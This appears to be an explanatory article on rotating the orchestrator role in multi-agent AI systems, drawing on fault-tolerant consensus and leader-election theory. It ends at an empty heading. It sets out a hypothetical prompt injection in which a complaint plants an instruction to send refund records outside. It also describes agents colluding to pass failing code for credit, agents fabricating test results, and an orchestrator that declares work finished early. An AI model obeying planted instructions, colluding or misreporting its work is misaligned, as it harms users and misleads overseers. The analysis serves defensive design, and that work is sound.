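# Rotating orchestrator roles in multi-agent AI systems as a safeguard

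## What an orchestrator does and what it means to rotate it

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a job among themselves. In each agent, a large language model (a program that generates text) chooses actions such as searching files, running code or sending messages, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these systems put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of planning the work, assigning parts of it to the other agents (the workers) and merging their results. Some experimenters call the orchestrator the manager, and its equivalent in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network, is the leader. *InconLens* (2026) counts central orchestration among the most widely used designs in practice.

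A system like this relies heavily on one agent. Rotation is one possible safeguard. The orchestrator role passes to another agent at set times, in a fixed order or by lot, whether or not the current holder has failed. The protection this gives depends on which powers move with the role and how much the new orchestrator differs from the old one.

### One task, seven agents

For example, a web shop that wants to let customers request refunds online might give the work to an orchestrator and six workers. One worker changes the database, one writes the refund logic, one builds the web page, one writes tests, one reviews the code for security and one updates the documentation.

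The orchestrator starts by planning. It reads the request and the existing code, then decides which tasks the job includes and which must wait for others. These decisions can greatly affect the result. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager maps the dependencies between pieces of code and assigns each piece only once everything it depends on is finished. In two runs on the same code library, the team's work passed 8.7% of the tests in one and 34.3% in the other, compared with 17.4% for a single agent working alone. In the better run, the manager assigned a file that many of the tests relied on, while in the worse run it kept several engineers busy on other files and never assigned that one. Two runs are too few to measure the effect, but they show how a manager's choice of what to assign can change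 the result.

The orchestrator then decides who does what and writes each worker's brief, so it controls whether the refund worker learns that large refunds need a human's approval. In the centralised system of *Agents that Matter* (2026), workers receive messages only from the lead agent. The lead has no tools for acting on the outside world, so it can influence the outcome only through what it writes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that workers under a central orchestrator generally cannot see the full task, which makes it hard for them to spot a missing requirement. Some products are less restrictive. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, workers can message each other and the user can talk to any of them directly, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

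Then the orchestrator collects reports, which arrive at different times. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), it can send out more workers, wait, or finish at each decision point. Software limits the time and the number of rounds, but within those limits the orchestrator decides when the job is done. Anthropic warns users that the lead agent sometimes declares the team finished while tasks are still open.

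The last step is merging. The lead agent in *AdaptOrch* (2026) resolves conflicts between workers' outputs. Geng and Neubig leave conflicts to the engineer who caused them, and their manager merges each engineer's separate copy of the code into the main version, by default without a detailed review. When they told the manager to review the code in every round, the pass rate on eight code libraries was 60.2%, against 55.1% when engineers checked only their own work. The run time rose from about 2,240 seconds to about 3,690. A designer can add such reviews no matter which agent is the orchestrator, so if a rotating system also adds them, some of its results come from the reviews.

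After merging, the orchestrator usually writes the report that the humans read. A designer doesn't have to give all these powers to the same agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that a system's specification should name, for each class of decision, either one agent with authority or a rule for combining several agents' outputs, such as a vote. Under such a scheme, the refund team could rotate the right to merge while planning stays with the same agent.

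### Three dangers to keep apart

A single point of failure is a component that stops the whole system when it fails. Suppose the orchestrator's session fails after four workers have reported. Their code stays unmerged, and the other two workers finish and wait for a reply that never comes. No agent has misbehaved, and nothing harmful reaches the shop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this risk among the drawbacks of centralised orchestration.

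Capture means that an outsider, or a single agent, gains lasting influence over whoever holds the role. Suppose an attacker files a customer complaint with a line telling AI agents to send a copy of every refund record to an outside address "for auditing". The orchestrator reads the complaint while planning, mistakes the line for a requirement, and copies it into the refund worker's brief and the project's notes. The work continues smoothly, which makes the capture hard to notice. The notes outlast the session, so the next orchestrator will read the instruction too.

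In collusion, two or more agents cooperate against the rules or against the interests of the people they work for. Suppose the shop scores its agents by the number of changes they get merged, and the refund code fails a test. The orchestrator suggests that the security reviewer let the code through, the reviewer approves it without running anything, and both get the credit. No outsider has corrupted either agent. Replacing the orchestrator would break up the pair, but the reviewer would remain and have the same incentive under the next orchestrator.

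Bad planning is a separate problem, and rotation helps with it only if the next orchestrator plans better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predict that an orchestrator's mistakes will cascade through the subtasks in ways that later checks cannot catch, and the 8.7% run looks like an example.

### Faults, safety and quorums

Distributed computing had terms for failing leaders long before language models existed. A component has a crash fault when it stops responding, and a Byzantine fault when it may do anything, including lie and tell different parties different things. A Byzantine orchestrator might tell the reviewer that the tests passed and tell the test writer that the reviewer is handling the problem. An orchestrator that makes up a test result out of confusion is as Byzantine as one that means to deceive. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea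 to language-model agents, where one saboteur can lower the quality of the group's answer or delay it.

Protocol designers want two properties from a system with such components. Safety means that the system never decides anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. "Safety" is narrower here than in most writing about AI, because "wrong" means breaking a rule that the designer has written down. For the refund team, safety might mean that two different versions of the code never both count as final, and liveness would then mean that some version eventually does. A team that never merges anything is safe in this sense, but it is useless to the shop because it lacks liveness.

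The usual tool is a quorum, the number of matching votes a protocol needs before it acts. The refund team might merge only when five of its seven agents approve; the right number depends on how many faulty agents the designer wants the system to tolerate. A quorum stops the orchestrator from acting alone, but the orchestrator still makes the proposals. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* objects that agents in existing leader-driven designs vote on one leader's proposal per round, so they can finalise a poor answer while better ones exist. A captured orchestrator is a worse problem, because if the briefs list the copying of refund records as a requirement, honest workers may well approve it in a vote that follows every rule of the protocol.

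### Ways to fill the role

The agents that may receive the role form the eligible pool, and the period for which one of them holds it is a term. A term can last for a whole task, for one round of work or for a set number of minutes. In the refund team the pool might be all seven agents. The main options are these:

- A fixed orchestrator holds the role from the first plan to the last merge.
- A standby takes over when the orchestrator stops responding, and otherwise stays out of the way.
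- In fixed-order rotation the agents take turns, for example with a new orchestrator after every merge. Anyone who knows the order knows who comes next.
- In random rotation the role moves at the same moments, but a lottery picks the next holder.
- In an election the other agents vote for the orchestrator.
- With no orchestrator, the agents pick tasks for themselves from a shared list.

A standby orchestrator needs a trigger to take over. Silence from the current orchestrator is easy to detect, but it doesn't help against capture, because a captured orchestrator keeps responding. Rotation is attractive because it needs no trigger, so the role moves even when nobody suspects a problem. However, it also removes good orchestrators on the same schedule as bad ones.

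Fixed orchestrators are easy to find in everyday use. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes a developer's set-up in which each project has one orchestrator that delegates the work and builds nothing itself. In Claude Code, the session that starts a team leads it for the team's lifetime, and users can't promote a worker or transfer leadership. *AdaptOrch* uses the term "round-robin" for how subtasks are spread over worker agents, so the term alone doesn't show that a system rotates its orchestrator.

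Elections come in weaker and stronger forms. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests whether language-model agents that exchange messages over a network can agree on a leader, and a group scores only if exactly one agent says at the end that it is the leader. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents propose answers and vote on them, and the agent whose answer wins then sees all the other answers and writes the final version. That agent is elected only to merge the answers, after most of the work is done.

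Systems without an orchestrator have had mixed results. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes work at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, where all agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Agents held their claims too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A better claiming mechanism fixed some of this, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin's team then split the agents into planners and workers, which solved most of the coordination problems. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) lists similar problems in groups of agents that exchange messages without explicit coordination: endless loops, tasks handed back and forth, and failure to notice that the work is done.

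A month after Lin, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reported a success without an orchestrator. Sixteen agents claimed tasks through lock files and produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, at a cost of just under $20,000. But they got stuck when the job became a single large task, compiling the Linux kernel, because all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with a new test set-up that gave each agent different files to debug, so he and the test suite were still doing part of an orchestrator's work. The two projects differed in model, task and tests, so attributing their different outcomes to any one of these would be rash.

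### How new is a new orchestrator?

Qi and colleagues describe an agent in terms of reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. A cruder division into four parts is more useful for discussing replacement: the model, its standing instructions, the agent's memory (the conversation so far and any notes it can read) and its permissions (the files, tools and credentials it may use). A handover transfers task state, memory and permissions from one orchestrator to the next. The "new" orchestrator may differ from the old one in all four parts or in almost none.

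At the low end, the shop closes the orchestrator's session and opens another with the same model, instructions, transcript and permissions. The old and new orchestrators are barely two agents, since they differ through the randomness in how a model picks its words. Reid and colleagues give this randomness as one reason an agent may act differently under identical conditions. Swapping sessions this way is enough to recover from a crash, and perhaps from a one-off slip, but it does nothing about the planted line in the notes.

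Changing the memory goes further, and developers already do it for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini started every session in a fresh container with no context and had the agents keep progress files to orient their successors. Lin still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. A fresh orchestrator without the old notes would drop the attacker's instruction, at least until it read the same complaint again, but it would also not know which four workers had finished. A handover has to keep the useful state and leave out the attacker's instruction, even though both are text and often in the same file.

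Switching to a different model removes weaknesses specific to the old one, but not common-cause faults, in which something the agents share, such as training data or a document, makes several of them fail together. Models also differ in how well they do the job. Lin found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding, so a rota across different models will give the role to weaker planners part of the time. New instructions can matter too, but if the mistake is in the shop's standing instructions, every orchestrator that receives them will repeat it.

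Permissions are the easiest part to forget. If an attacker has stolen the credential that allows merging, switching to a new model with a blank memory won't stop them while that credential still works. Claude Code shows that an agent can inherit another's model and permissions without its memory. According to Anthropic, a worker there by default gets the lead's model and, with one exception, starts in the lead's permission mode, but does not get its conversation history. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so do all the workers. A team that rotates its orchestrator has to decide whether to transfer the right to merge at each handover, removing it from the old holder, or let all seven agents keep it throughout. The second is simpler to run, but it lets an attacker get bad code into the shop by compromising any of the seven agents.

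## How fault-tolerant protocols replace a failed or dishonest leader

Database engineers have had to replace failed leaders for decades. They usually keep identical copies of the data on several servers, called replicas, and one leader puts incoming changes in order. If every replica starts in the same state and applies the same changes in the same order, the copies stay identical and another replica can take over. This leader has a much narrower job than an orchestrator, because it puts other people's requests in order and seldom writes anything of its own. There are proofs for that narrow job, and in them most of the protection against dishonest leaders comes from the votes of the other replicas rather than from changing the leader.

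### When leaders only crash

Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout presented in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014), deals with leaders that stop responding. A typical cluster has five servers and can survive the loss of any two. Each server keeps a log, a numbered list of changes, and the leader's job is to get the same log onto all of them.

Raft divides time into numbered terms. A working leader sends the other servers regular messages called heartbeats. Each of those servers runs a timer of random length, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts it at every heartbeat. If the timer runs out, the server raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.

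A server votes only once per term, for the first eligible candidate that asks, and a candidate needs a majority of the whole cluster to win. This means a term can have at most one winner. In a cluster of five, for example, two winners would need at least six votes. If the candidates split the vote and nobody wins, the servers try again in a new term. Because their timers are random, one server usually starts well before the rest.

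The old leader may have temporarily lost its connection rather than crashed, and it may still be sending instructions. But every message carries a term number, and servers reject messages from an older term, so the old leader can no longer get a majority to store anything. It steps down as soon as it receives a message with a higher term number.

The election also protects finished work. A leader treats a change as final, or committed, once a majority of servers have stored it. A server won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The majority that stored the change and the majority that elects the next leader must share at least one server, so a candidate without the change can't win. In the refund team, four finished reports would survive the orchestrator's crash as long as most of the team had recorded them.

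An older algorithm, which Chandra and Toueg published in 1996, rotates the coordinator role in a fixed order instead of holding elections. Among *n* processes, number (*r* mod *n*) + 1 coordinates round *r*, so everyone knows the order in advance. Each process sends the coordinator its current preferred value and the round in which it adopted that value. The coordinator waits for a majority of these messages, picks the most recently adopted value and sends it to everyone. Each process then adopts the value and acknowledges it, unless it suspects that the coordinator has crashed, in which case it refuses and moves on to the next round. The value is final once a majority acknowledge it. Any later coordinator must also hear from a majority, which includes at least one process that adopted the value, so that coordinator will propose the same value. A false suspicion can waste a round but can't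 produce a wrong answer, provided that fewer than half the processes crash.

Chandra and Toueg credit the rotating coordinator to earlier papers, going back to 1982. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, calls their algorithm impractical because it sends so many messages, but says it has many of the features that practical protocols such as Raft rely on.

These methods don't protect against a leader that lies. Ongaro and Ousterhout guarantee Raft's safety only under non-Byzantine conditions. When a follower's log disagrees with the leader's, the leader overwrites the follower's conflicting entries with its own. The follower checks that a new entry follows the previous one, but not that a client requested it. A dishonest server that wins a fair election can therefore write any entries it likes to the log.

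### How many honest members it takes

The classic result on components that send false messages comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In its scenario, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

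This is impossible with three generals and one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that his order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is in fact the traitor and sent both orders, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger groups and show that coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

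They also show that unforgeable signatures remove this limit, since a lieutenant can produce the commander's signed order as evidence. But that solution needs a reliable deadline after which a missing message counts as unsent, and real networks don't have one. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) therefore needs the larger number even with signatures. If *f* of the *n* replicas may be faulty, the group must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty replicas may stay silent. But the silent replicas may also be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of the replies that did arrive come from dishonest ones. The *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* dishonest ones, so the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members.

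A group of 3*f* + 1 members, at most *f* of them faulty, uses quorums of 2*f* + 1. Two quorums contain 4*f* + 2 votes between them, so at least *f* + 1 members must belong to both. At least one of those members is honest, meaning only that it follows the protocol. An honest member never votes for two conflicting proposals in the same slot and term, so two such proposals can't both reach a quorum.

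For the seven agents of the refund team, *f* is 2 and the quorum is 5. No other quorum size works:

| Votes needed, out of 7 | Smallest overlap between two quorums | Honest agents certain to be in the overlap | Reachable if both faulty agents stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | No |

Counting votes also shows that two conflicting versions can't both be accepted. Suppose a dishonest orchestrator shows version A of the refund code to some agents and version B to others. The five honest agents have one vote each and the two liars can vote for both versions, so there are at most nine votes. Accepting both versions would take ten.

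### Two votes and a change of leader

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, applies this rule. Its terms are called views and its leader is called the primary. A client sends a signed request to the primary, which assigns the request the next sequence number and proposes it to the other replicas. Each replica accepts the proposal only if the signatures are genuine, the view is current, and it hasn't already accepted a different request for that number in the same view.

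Each replica that accepts the proposal sends a "prepare" vote to all the others. In a group of seven, a replica waits until it has the proposal and four matching prepare votes, including its own but none from the primary. The proposal and votes together form a quorum of five, so no other request can take that number in this view. The replica then sends a "commit" vote and carries out the request once it has five matching commit votes. The client accepts a result once three replicas report it, because at least one of them must be honest.

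One round of voting would be enough if the primary never changed. But a single replica might receive the five matching votes, carry out the request and then lose contact, leaving the next primary with no record of it. The commit round prevents this by ensuring that at least three honest replicas hold proof that the request passed its first vote before any honest replica carries it out. The next primary has to collect reports from five of the seven replicas, which leaves out only two, so at least one report will contain the proof.

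Replicas change the primary when requests stop getting through. Each replica starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the replica has carried out the request, it stops taking part in the current view and sends the next primary a report containing its proofs. The replicas don't need an election, because the next primary is the one whose number equals the view number modulo *n*, the number of replicas. With replicas numbered 0 to 6, for example, replica 2 is the primary in view 9. The new primary publishes the reports it received and the list of requests that follows from them, and the other replicas recompute the list before they accept it.

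The reports have to contain proof because counting matching reports isn't safe. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* gives the example of an old primary that assigned two requests to the same number. Up to 2*f* replicas, or four of the seven, may then report the wrong request, because *f* dishonest replicas can be joined by *f* honest ones that accepted the old primary's assignment. The protocol therefore uses certificates, which are sets of matching signed messages from 2*f* + 1 different replicas. Any replica can check a certificate for itself, no matter which replica sent it.

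A single faulty replica can't force out a good primary, because a view change requires requests from at least *f* + 1 replicas. If the next view also fails, the replicas wait longer before trying to replace the primary after that, so that an honest primary on a slow network eventually gets enough time.

Castro and Liskov built a file system on the protocol and found it 3% slower than a standard one without replication. Their software didn't yet carry out view changes, so the 3% includes time spent on voting but not on replacing a primary.

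### Changing leader with every proposal

In PBFT a leader keeps the role until something goes wrong, partly because replacing it requires many signatures and similar codes. Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) calculate in *HotStuff* that the number needed for one change of leader grows with the cube of the group's size, so doubling the group multiplies it by about eight. In their own protocol, doubling the group only doubles the number, and a new leader needs no more of them than one who stays.

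They achieve this with a third round of voting and a shorter certificate. The leader combines the votes of 2*f* + 1 replicas into a single signature that anyone can check. A new leader asks 2*f* + 1 replicas for the latest certificate each has seen, takes the one from the highest view and continues from there. The extra round ensures that enough honest replicas know about a proposal before any of them commits itself to it, so the new leader will hear of it. In the "chained" version, the leader changes with every proposal, and votes on a new proposal also count as later-round votes on the ones before it.

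Yin and colleagues prove safety before specifying who leads or when a view ends, which is the most useful part of the paper for judging rotation. They note that these choices "will not affect safety of the protocol, though they do matter to liveness". A designer could use a rota, a lottery or the same leader forever, and two conflicting decisions would still be impossible. Progress is guaranteed if the rota eventually reaches every replica and views become long enough for an honest leader to finish.

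A fixed order also limits how long the group waits for an honest leader. All *n* members lead once before anyone leads again, so at most *f* faulty leaders can come in a row. In the refund team, the worst case is two faulty orchestrators in a row, followed by an honest one. A lottery that draws from all members each time has no such limit, since it can pick the same faulty agent three times in a row.

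One honest leader isn't always enough, however, because in chained protocols a proposal becomes final only after several leaders in a row have built on it. Abraham, Crooks and colleagues (2022) found in *BeeGees* that existing protocols of this type needed three or four consecutive honest leaders, depending on the design. In their example, four replicas, one of them faulty, take turns leading under HotStuff. Any four turns in a row include the faulty replica, so it can keep the group from ever finalising anything. It does this by withholding a certificate when its turn comes, which looks much like an ordinary delay.

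The same problem can affect the refund team. Two faulty agents split the five honest ones on the rota into runs of five and zero, four and one, or three and two. HotStuff's chained version needs a run of four honest agents, so a three-two split lets the faulty agents block every decision, even though the protocol tolerates two faulty agents. If the faulty agents' places on the rota are random, that split occurs a third of the time.

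Choosing leaders at random avoids a permanent block but can still be slow. In a simulation with randomly placed faulty replicas and randomly chosen leaders, Abraham and colleagues found that HotStuff took 12 rounds on average to finalise a proposal, about three times as many as without faults, and 129 in the worst case they saw. Their protocol doesn't need consecutive honest leaders. It works out whether a conflicting certificate could exist by using information from the proposal messages that earlier protocols threw away.

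### What rotation adds to the votes

The votes on each proposal stop a bad leader from getting conflicting or forged decisions accepted. If the leader stalls, replacing it gets the group moving again. Castro and Liskov call this replacement a view change and describe it as the part of their protocol that provides liveness.

Suppose the refund team adopts the rota but not the votes. Each orchestrator merges code on its own authority and passes the role on after a set time. If an orchestrator crashes, the team loses one turn, which is better than having a fixed orchestrator that never comes back. But a dishonest agent can merge whatever it likes during its turn, and the rota guarantees that it will get one. The handover is also weaker than PBFT's, because the new orchestrator has only its predecessor's notes, while PBFT's new primary receives certificates that it can check.

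A team with votes but no rota has the opposite problem. A dishonest orchestrator can't get two versions of the code accepted, but it can stall the project for good. It can also leave out work it doesn't like, such as a security fix, because the other agents can't vote for something that nobody has proposed.

Abraham and colleagues explain that blockchain designers change leaders often because a working leader can censor or reorder transactions without breaking a rule, and a short turn limits this to one batch. But Niu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Leader Rotation Is Not Enough* that in four chained protocols, a dishonest leader could displace batches that honest leaders had proposed without violating safety.

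### Do the assumptions hold for written plans?

These guarantees require that the number of faulty members stay within a limit, that members know who sent each message, that messages eventually arrive, and that a mechanical check can tell valid proposals from invalid ones. An orchestrator writes plans and briefs in ordinary language, and some of these assumptions fit that work much better than others.

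If the refund team has three faulty agents instead of two, and each votes for both of two conflicting versions, their six votes and the four honest ones are just enough to accept both. Castro and Liskov also assume that replicas fail independently, and they suggest giving each one different code, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. Seven sessions of one model are far less independent. It is also hard to decide which agents are faulty. The proofs treat a replica as either faulty or honest, but an agent may review one change carefully and make up a test result for the next. The limit of two faulty agents then has to hold separately for every vote, and a designer can't confirm it in advance by picking out the good agents.

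**Known senders.** This assumption is probably the easiest to meet. Ordinary software can hold the signing keys and label each message, so that no worker can pose as the security reviewer. The keys have to stay out of the agents' reach. The list of voters also has to be fixed, or an orchestrator that can start new workers could create five and have its own quorum. Signatures show only which agent sent a message, not where its content came from. The planted instruction to copy refund records would reach the workers under the orchestrator's valid signature.

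PBFT and HotStuff need messages to arrive eventually, but only to make progress, so a late message can't cause a wrong decision. In an agent team, lost messages are probably a smaller problem than deciding how long to wait before replacing the orchestrator. Raft's timers run for a fraction of a second, while the coding runs that Geng and Neubig timed lasted from about 37 minutes to an hour. Heartbeats don't help much, because the software around a model can keep sending them while the model makes no progress. PBFT's timer is a better fit because it tracks whether a request has been completed. But if the refund team allows an hour per orchestrator, two that stall in a row will delay it by at least two hours.

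Of the protocols' assumptions, **a mechanical test of validity** fits AI agents worst. A PBFT replica can check a signature, a view number and a sequence number without judgement. Replicas must also be deterministic, so that the same operation in the same state always gives the same result. Lamport and colleagues likewise base majority voting on the assumption that all working processors produce the same output. Five honest agents that each plan the refund feature will write five different plans, so a protocol that counts matching plans would never reach a quorum.

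The team can avoid this by voting yes or no on a single text, the orchestrator's plan. The overlap argument then works as before, and two different plans can't both become final. This stops an orchestrator from giving the tester one plan and the reviewer another, but it doesn't make the plan good. Lamport and colleagues wanted their loyal generals to agree on a plan, and also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They called the second condition "hard to formalize" because it requires saying exactly what a bad plan is, and they didn't try. They did argue that in a simple choice, such as whether to attack or retreat, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice can be called bad. That argument doesn't hold for written plans, because honest reviewers might divide evenly on a bad plan if half of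 them overlooked the line about copying refund records.

Voting on quality also weakens the guarantee of progress. Yin and colleagues prove that an honest leader will get a decision, but their proof assumes that every honest replica votes for a valid proposal. If the two faulty agents in the refund team stay silent, all five honest agents have to approve the plan, and one that prefers a different design can block it. Lowering the quorum to four would get the plan through, but two quorums might then have no honest agent in common. A harmful plan needs approval from three honest agents as well as the two faulty ones. This requirement is a serious obstacle only if the reviewers make different mistakes, because reviewers who tend to miss the same thing could all approve the plan.

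Castro and Liskov have a method for values with no single right answer. The primary collects a value from each of 2*f* + 1 replicas, and all replicas then apply the same fixed rule, such as taking the median. With five values, at most two of them dishonest, the median always falls within the range of the honest values. The refund team could use the median to set the amount above which a refund needs a human's approval, but five written plans have no median.

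A designer can still use software, rather than prose, to settle some decisions. Software can check whether the tests pass on a clean copy of the code, whether a merge changes files outside the assigned task, and whether a worker has asked for access to an outside address. Every honest agent gets the same result from these checks, so the protocols' guarantees apply to them much more directly than to the choice of plan.

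Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their protocol doesn't protect secrets, because replicas generally need to read the data they work on and a faulty one may leak it. In the refund team, a worker compromised by the planted instruction can send out the refund records without proposing anything or waiting for a vote, if it has access to them and to the internet. Restricting who can read the records would do more to prevent this than any quorum or rota.

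## Choosing a leader when some candidates cheat

PBFT's primaries take turns in an order that everyone knows. In the refund team, a fixed order gives two dishonest agents the orchestrator role for at most two terms in every seven. But an attacker who knows the order also knows whom to target next. If the team will merge its payment code in the fifth term, the attacker can ignore six agents and spend days on the one that will be in charge. They can steal that agent's credentials, plant instructions in files that only it reads, or knock it offline when its turn comes. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017), in *Algorand*, make a similar objection to blockchains with a fixed set of servers, because attackers know which machines to compromise or disconnect.

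Elections and lotteries do away with the timetable, but an attacker can manipulate both.

### Bought, split and invented votes

Under majority voting, an attacker who controls four of the seven agents chooses every orchestrator. In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) point out that one attack may win a majority, because modern computers run similar software and tend to share security holes. Seven sessions of one model would also tend to share them.

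Dishonest agents need fewer votes to win when honest voters disagree. If the candidate with the most votes wins and the five honest agents each vote for someone different, the two dishonest agents can elect their candidate with just their own two votes. In Mowbray and Gollmann's extreme example, a candidate with 239 supporters wins even though the other 241 voters all like him least, because each of the 241 prefers himself.

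An attacker can also invent voters. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this trick its name. If a dishonest agent registers six extra identities in the refund team, it has seven of the 13 votes, or seven of the 13 tickets in a lottery.

Douceur asked how participants who know each other only through messages could tell whether two identities belong to the same machine. Without a central authority, they can only set tasks that one machine couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. He proved four limits on such tests:

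- A machine with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, an attacker can take them one after another and create any number of identities.
- If newcomers can join when *q* existing members vouch for them, *q* dishonest members can vouch for as many false ones as they like.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, it can gain 20.

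Douceur concluded that large open networks can't prevent one participant from posing as many without some authority that certifies identities. Tests meant to detect duplicate identities would be even less useful among AI agents, because starting another session is easy. But a company that runs its own agents can act as that authority, since it starts every session and can keep a list of them.

### Drawing lots in public

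A lottery needs a random number that nobody controls. The participants could produce one together, and computer scientists have studied since the 1980s how well this works when some participants cheat. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) surveys a model, introduced by Ben-Or and Linial, in which participants communicate only over a public channel. The cheaters work together and have unlimited computing power, so encryption is useless against them. In each round they can also wait for all the honest messages before sending their own.

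Suppose each agent announces a random bit, 0 or 1, and the result is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If every agent is honest, the result is a fair coin flip. But the last agent to speak has heard all the other bits, so it can choose its own bit to produce either result, no matter how many honest agents take part.

Saks proposed a better method, baton passing. Each holder passes the baton to a random agent that hasn't had it yet, and the last agent to receive it becomes the leader. Cheaters do best by always passing it to an honest agent, which eliminates that agent unless it is the last to receive the baton. If an honest agent starts, a formula in Dodis's survey puts the chance that one of the refund team's two dishonest agents becomes the leader at 47%, compared with 33% if they passed the baton at random.

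Feige's 1999 lightest-bin protocol tolerates many more cheaters in large groups. Each agent publicly picks one of two bins at random. The agents in the bin with fewer members go on to the next round, and the process repeats until one agent is left.

Suppose 30 of 40 agents are honest and split evenly, 15 to each bin. The ten cheaters see this before they choose. If they all join the same bin, it has 25 members and loses to the smaller one, so every cheater is eliminated. They do best by splitting five and five, which puts 15 honest agents and five cheaters in the winning bin, the same proportion as before. The cheaters gain only when the honest agents split unevenly. If the split is 18 to 12, seven cheaters can join the smaller group and three the larger, making bins of 19 and 21. Cheaters then hold 37% of the places in the winning bin instead of 25%.

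Large groups rarely split very unevenly, but small ones often do. With five honest agents and two cheaters, as in the refund team, there are three cases:

| How the honest agents split | Probability | Best move for the two cheaters | Their chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2/32 | Both take the empty bin | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | 10/32 | Both join the single agent, then pick different bins in the next round | 100% |
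| 3 and 2 | 20/32 | One joins each bin | 50% |

Overall, a cheater becomes leader 69% of the time under this protocol. Choosing the leader at random would reduce that to 29%, so the refund team shouldn't use the protocol.

*MPC for Tech Giants (GMPC)* (2022) gives a formula that shows how large the bins have to be. If a share *a* of *n* participants is dishonest and each bin holds about *c* participants, the chance that the dishonest share of the winning bin reaches *b* is at most (*n*/*c*) × exp(−(*b* − *a*)²*c* / (2(1 − *a*))). When a quarter of 10,000 participants are dishonest and each bin holds about 1,000, the chance that the dishonest share reaches 40% is at most about three in a million. With bins of 100, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

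Using many bins makes the group shrink faster, so the number of rounds grows roughly as log\* *n*, the number of times one must take the logarithm of *n* to get down to 1. For 65,536 participants, log\* *n* is four. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that this is close to the best possible. With slightly fewer rounds and slightly shorter messages, no protocol could withstand a fixed share of cheaters.

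No protocol in this model works once half the participants are corrupt. Saks's argument treats a coin flip as a game between two equal teams, one trying to get 0 and the other 1. It assumes that the agents speak one at a time, which only makes cheating harder. All the moves are public, the game has a fixed length and it can't end in a draw, so one of the teams must have a winning strategy. That strategy works against every possible reply, including honest agents' random ones, so an attacker who controls that team can decide the result of the coin flip.

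The same limit applies to choosing a leader, because the leader could then flip a coin for everyone. If an honest agent always had some chance of becoming leader, heads and tails would each always have some chance too, which is impossible by the argument above.

These results also assume that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) reports that most of the research makes this assumption. Dodis notes that electing a leader makes no sense against an attacker who can choose later, because the attacker can wait for the result and corrupt the winner.

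### The last agent to reveal

Real attackers have limited computing power, so agents can use cryptography. In a commit-and-reveal scheme, each agent picks a random bit and publishes a commitment, a code computed from the bit and a long random number. The code hides the bit and prevents the agent from changing it later. The agents reveal their bits only after all the commitments are in, so no agent can choose its bit in response to the others. They then combine the bits as before.

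The last agent to reveal still has an advantage. Suppose agent A becomes the orchestrator if the result is 0 and agent B if it is 1, and a dishonest agent who reveals last wants B. The other six agents have revealed bits that combine to 0, and the dishonest agent's hidden bit is also 0, so it knows before anyone else that A will win. It can't change its bit, but it can refuse to reveal it and pretend to have crashed. If the team responds with a fresh draw, B's overall chance rises from 50% to 75%.

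Ignoring the missing bit would be even worse. The dishonest agent could commit to a 1, then either reveal it to reverse the result of the other six bits or withhold it to leave that result unchanged, so it could always get the candidate it wants.

The team could punish agents that don't reveal, but that would also punish honest agents that had crashed. Another remedy is for each agent to give the others encrypted pieces of its bit in advance, so that enough agents together can recover the bit. Researchers have looked for manipulation by withholding in Ethereum's live lottery for block proposers.

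### Private lotteries

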